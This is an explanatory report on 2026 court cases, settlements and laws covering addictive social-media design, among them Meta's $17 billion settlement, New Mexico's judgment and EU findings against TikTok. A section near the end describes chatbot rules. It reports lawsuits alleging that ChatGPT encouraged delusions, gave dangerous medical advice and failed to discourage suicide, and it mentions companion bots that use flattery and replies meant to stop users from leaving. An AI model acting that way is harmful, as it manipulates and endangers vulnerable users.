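The argument applies best to limits on time. A change that makes each visit more worthwhile can bring people back, so a company can gain from making it on its own. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-like videos and Facebook's quality terms raised use in the long run, but a firm that relies on two-week tests may reject such changes.

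### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, known in court as Kaley. She said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

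The plaintiff's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay because Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act shields platforms from liability for what other people post. After the verdict, Meta said she had been addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms themselves, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

A company can measure autoplay's effect on viewing by showing two groups the same videos, one with autoplay and one without. Meta still has a point that the effect depends on content, since autoplay wouldn't keep anyone watching a blank screen. Ranking is harder to separate from content because a ranking algorithm works by changing which of other people's posts a user sees.

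In June the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, rejected the companies' requests to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July. The outcome could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, but the jury decided only what had happened to one woman, so its verdict doesn't show how many other users the same features have harmed.

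### The New Mexico judgment

New Mexico's case against Meta put more of the company's internal research on the public record. In the first phase, a jury had to estimate how many people under 18 in the state had used the platforms because Meta hadn't properly informed them of the risks. It found 75,000 violations of consumer law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

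In the second phase, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid found on 6 August that Meta's platforms had created a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms the community at large. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million. Of this, $420 million will go towards treatment for young people, according to ABC News' *Court orders Meta to pay $567M to address kids' mental health online* (2026).

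The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) quotes a Meta presentation from May 2020: "Approval and acceptance are huge rewards for teens". The presentation listed likes, comments, follows and notifications among the things that keep teenagers coming back. One graphic had arrows leading from fewer notifications to fewer sessions to less time spent. Meta's staff thus described likes much as Lindström and colleagues did, as rewards that lead to more use.

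Another presentation, from August 2022, reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed behaviour associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% used the app at times likely to displace sleep. Such figures show that Meta knew many teenagers used Instagram in unhealthy ways, but they do not show how many would have slept more with a different design.

The judgment also concerns sexual approaches to children. According to an internal document from June 2019, teenagers made up 26% of the people Instagram recommended to groomers. In 2020 an employee wrote that "People You May Know", a feature that suggests contacts, was responsible for 80% of rule-breaking contacts between adults and minors. A recommender that connects people with whatever interests them therefore seems to have contributed to the danger. Estimating how much it contributed would also require knowing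 how often it recommended teenagers to other adults.

The state had asked for fundamental changes to addictive features. Biedscheid ordered Meta to show regular screens explaining its safety tools, to report on its progress twice a year and to try to build a model that predicts which users are under 13. He wouldn't order Meta to verify the ages of all children, partly because federal privacy law limits what data it can collect from those under 13. He also thought it would be "inequitable and unduly injurious" to burden Meta and not its competitors. Meta said it would appeal.

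### Meta's settlement with 47 states

Twelve days after the New Mexico judgment, four states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. They accused it of designing features that led children to use Facebook and Instagram compulsively, and of misleading the public about the risks. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the jury that the company had focused on how often and how long people used its products, according to the Associated Press article *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

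Meta settled on 26 August with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, admitting no wrongdoing. A judge approved the agreement the next day. It will cost Meta up to about $17 billion over ten years, or about $18 billion including a separate agreement with Texas (AEI, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception*, 2026).

The table lists the main changes for users under 18, based on Meta's announcement and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The last column gives the most similar test described so far.

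| Feature | Default for users under 18 | Most similar test |
|---|---|---|
| Daily time on Facebook and Instagram combined | Two-hour limit that only a parent can lift | TikTok's optional limit: 1.5 minutes less a day |
| Night-time use | Block from midnight to 6 a.m. that only a parent can lift | Sleep reminders in a Chinese video app: more late-night use |
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours | Three batches a day: less stress in a small trial |
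| Prompts to stop | After every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes a day | Danish obstacles: 31–36% less activity |
| Like counts | Hidden on everyone's posts, including the user's own | Hiding other people's counts: slightly less comparison, no better mood |
| Home feed | Personalised, with a non-personalised option | Assigned semi-chronological feeds: 10–20% less time |

Several of these rules are stricter than any that were tested. A teenager could dismiss TikTok's limit herself, but will need a parent to lift Meta's. Unlike Instagram's trial, the settlement also hides a teenager's own like counts. This could reduce how much she posts, though she may still judge from comments how well her posts do. Direct messages are exempt from the time limit and the night block.

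The settlement leaves the most distinctive parts of the feed in place. It does not cover infinite scroll, which loads new posts for as long as the user keeps scrolling (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Meta says teenagers will be able to turn off autoplay, but they must do so themselves unless a parent requires it. The non-personalised option applies only to the home feed. In an interview, Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University called this option a "major missed opportunity" because few users change their defaults and many dislike chronological feeds (quoted in Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). She would have preferred feeds based on topics and people chosen by users.

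Spread over ten years, the full payment comes to about $1.7 billion a year, less than 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Rossini (2026), in *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax*, argues that the deal also puts pressure on TikTok and YouTube. About 30% of the money is due only if those two companies adopt a one-hour limit, a night block and age checks, and pay matching sums. If rivals accept similar terms, Meta's own limit will drop to one hour and its night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. The conditional payment gives the states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors, which could lead to the outcome in the last row of the two-app example.

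An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data and staff and can report concerns to the states. Its recommendations are mostly non-binding, and the states apparently have to keep its reports confidential. Parents and researchers may therefore never find out whether the changes worked.

### California's law on addictive feeds

California's SB 976 bars platforms from showing minors a feed personalised from their past behaviour unless a parent consents, and by default limits a minor's feed to an hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block key parts of the law, arguing that they violate free speech.

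Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* that Judge Edward Davila refused on 5 August to block the law. The companies seeking to block it relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that protects their choices about which content to allow. Davila accepted that banning posts about self-harm expresses a value judgement, but reasoned that a platform recommends cat videos because it predicts that the user will watch them, not because its managers think cats are good. He called such a feed "merely a mirror" of users' own perceived interests.

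This describes the predictions in a feed score better than it describes the weights, which the company chooses. Quality terms involve even more judgement. Davila's distinction could therefore give less protection to a feed that maximises engagement than to one that demotes clickbait or favours reliable sources. That might encourage companies to add quality terms, if only to strengthen their case in court.

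His ruling is preliminary and doesn't settle how judges will treat other features. In 2025 a federal appeals court blocked a California rule on minors' like counts because there were less restrictive ways to protect their mental health.

### The European cases against TikTok

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission enforces these duties and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Failing to do either is itself a breach, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that a platform made a particular teenager ill, as Kaley's lawyers had to.

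On 6 February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken these rules through infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised feed. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and that users could easily dismiss its time-management tools. The Commission suggested that TikTok would need to change its basic design, for example by phasing out infinite scroll and introducing effective breaks. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them.

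The European Commission published a second set of preliminary findings on 6 November, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. They concern rabbit holes, in which TikTok recommends more of one kind of video the more a user interacts with it, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Any recommender trained on user behaviour will tend to do this unless its designers prevent it. A lonely viewer may watch such videos to the end because they describe her life, but her viewing doesn't show whether they help her.

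The Commission's findings are preliminary, and TikTok can still inspect the evidence, reply in writing and offer binding commitments to change its service. The Commission can then accept the commitments, close the case or issue a final decision with a fine.

The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law to deal with addictive design, deceptive interfaces and some features of games. The Commission's work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the law is unlikely to bind companies for some years. It could have the most effect on apps too small to fall under the Digital Services Act's strictest duties.

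### Rules and lawsuits on chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

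The reminders will reach only extremely heavy users. In the four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, even the group that talked longest averaged about six minutes a day. Allan Brooks, who spent some 300 hours in three weeks on his supposed mathematical discovery, talked long enough to trigger about four reminders a day, but SB 243 requires them only for minors. New York has a similar law that also covers adults.

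An earlier draft of California's SB 243 would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other ways of encouraging people to use companion chatbots more. Legislators removed this part before the bill passed. The final law doesn't limit flattery, relationship levels or replies designed to stop a user from leaving, so most of companion apps' engagement methods remain legal in the state.

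Lawsuits may affect some of them indirectly. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

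These allegations are unproven. If the states can show that OpenAI misled the public, they may not need to prove how much of the behaviour came from training on users' approval, which even OpenAI has not quantified. A chatbot company also has a weaker defence under Section 230 than a social network does, because its own model writes the answers.

### Free speech, privacy and weak evidence

In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal* (2026), the lawyer Jeff Kosseff objects that Meta's settlement lets the states impose restrictions they couldn't legally impose themselves. He calls this "jawboning", meaning that officials pressure a company to limit other people's speech. He doubts that Meta agreed freely, because it had warned that penalties in the case could reach $1.4 trillion. He points out that the settlement hides like counts although a court had blocked California's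 attempt to regulate them by law. It also covers content such as "risky stunts", and he fears that rules on drugs and eating disorders could cut teenagers off from helpful information.

Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Jackson interviewed, shares some of these worries but thinks the constitutional questions about the settlement are largely resolved because both sides consented. Their consent addresses the legal objection better than the moral one, since the teenagers whose feeds will change weren't party to the deal. But the objection is much weaker for some terms than for others. Turning off notifications at night delays speech by a few hours regardless of its content, whereas a rule against risky stunts requires someone to decide which videos it covers.

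The privacy objection also applies to adults. To treat teenagers differently, Meta has to estimate every user's age. If 10% of a million users are under 18, a model that correctly flags 95% of them but also flags 5% of adults will flag 95,000 teenagers and 45,000 adults. Almost a third of the people who have to prove their age will then be adults, some of whom may have good reasons to stay anonymous. Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, told PBS that companies can verify age in a way that protects privacy, "but it is not easy". The alternative in the New Mexico order is to infer age from a user's friends and the content the user posts and views, which avoids identity documents but relies on closer monitoring.

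Critics also say the courts have gone further than the science, given how much researchers disagree about addiction and harm to teenagers. The New Mexico judgment relies partly on trends over time, such as a 16% rise in persistent sadness or hopelessness among the state's high-school students between 2013 and 2023. Such a trend can't show how much of the rise Meta caused. Biedscheid accepted that poverty, violence and other causes also matter. According to the privacy association IAPP, he applied the principle that a defendant must take the plaintiff as he finds him, which means a company is still responsible for harming people who were already vulnerable.

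This reply is sound on who should pay, but it doesn't show that a given design change will help. AEI describes the settlement as a ten-year experiment, which Florida and New Mexico did not join. If Meta applies the new rules only where it has to, researchers could compare changes in teenagers' sleep and mood in those two states with changes in neighbouring states, much as Braghieri and colleagues did with colleges that got Facebook at different times.

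### Where the law barely reaches

Most of the new American rules protect only minors. Neither Meta's settlement nor SB 976 gives adults in California a right to an alternative to a personalised feed. The EU's Digital Services Act also protects adults, and requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. But its strictest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which excludes many games, fitness apps and language courses.

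Leaderboards, streaks and personalised matchmaking for adults have attracted little legal attention. General consumer law forbids deception, and in 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million over designs that had tricked *Fortnite* players into unwanted purchases. A language learner would find it much harder to sue over a league that led her to repeat easy Spanish lessons every Sunday night, because she lost time rather than money, the league's rules were visible, and another learner may have benefited from it.

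Employment law largely governs workplace scoreboards that rank staff by AI use. The Meta employees who blame token dashboards for their dismissal are relying on protections for people who take leave, not on any rule against such rankings. Employers in most of the United States can publish these rankings even if employees inflate their numbers.

Gig workers in Europe are gaining somewhat more protection. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. A driver might invoke it against a quest that keeps raising her target when she is exhausted. The directive doesn't cover office workers whose employers rank them by token use.
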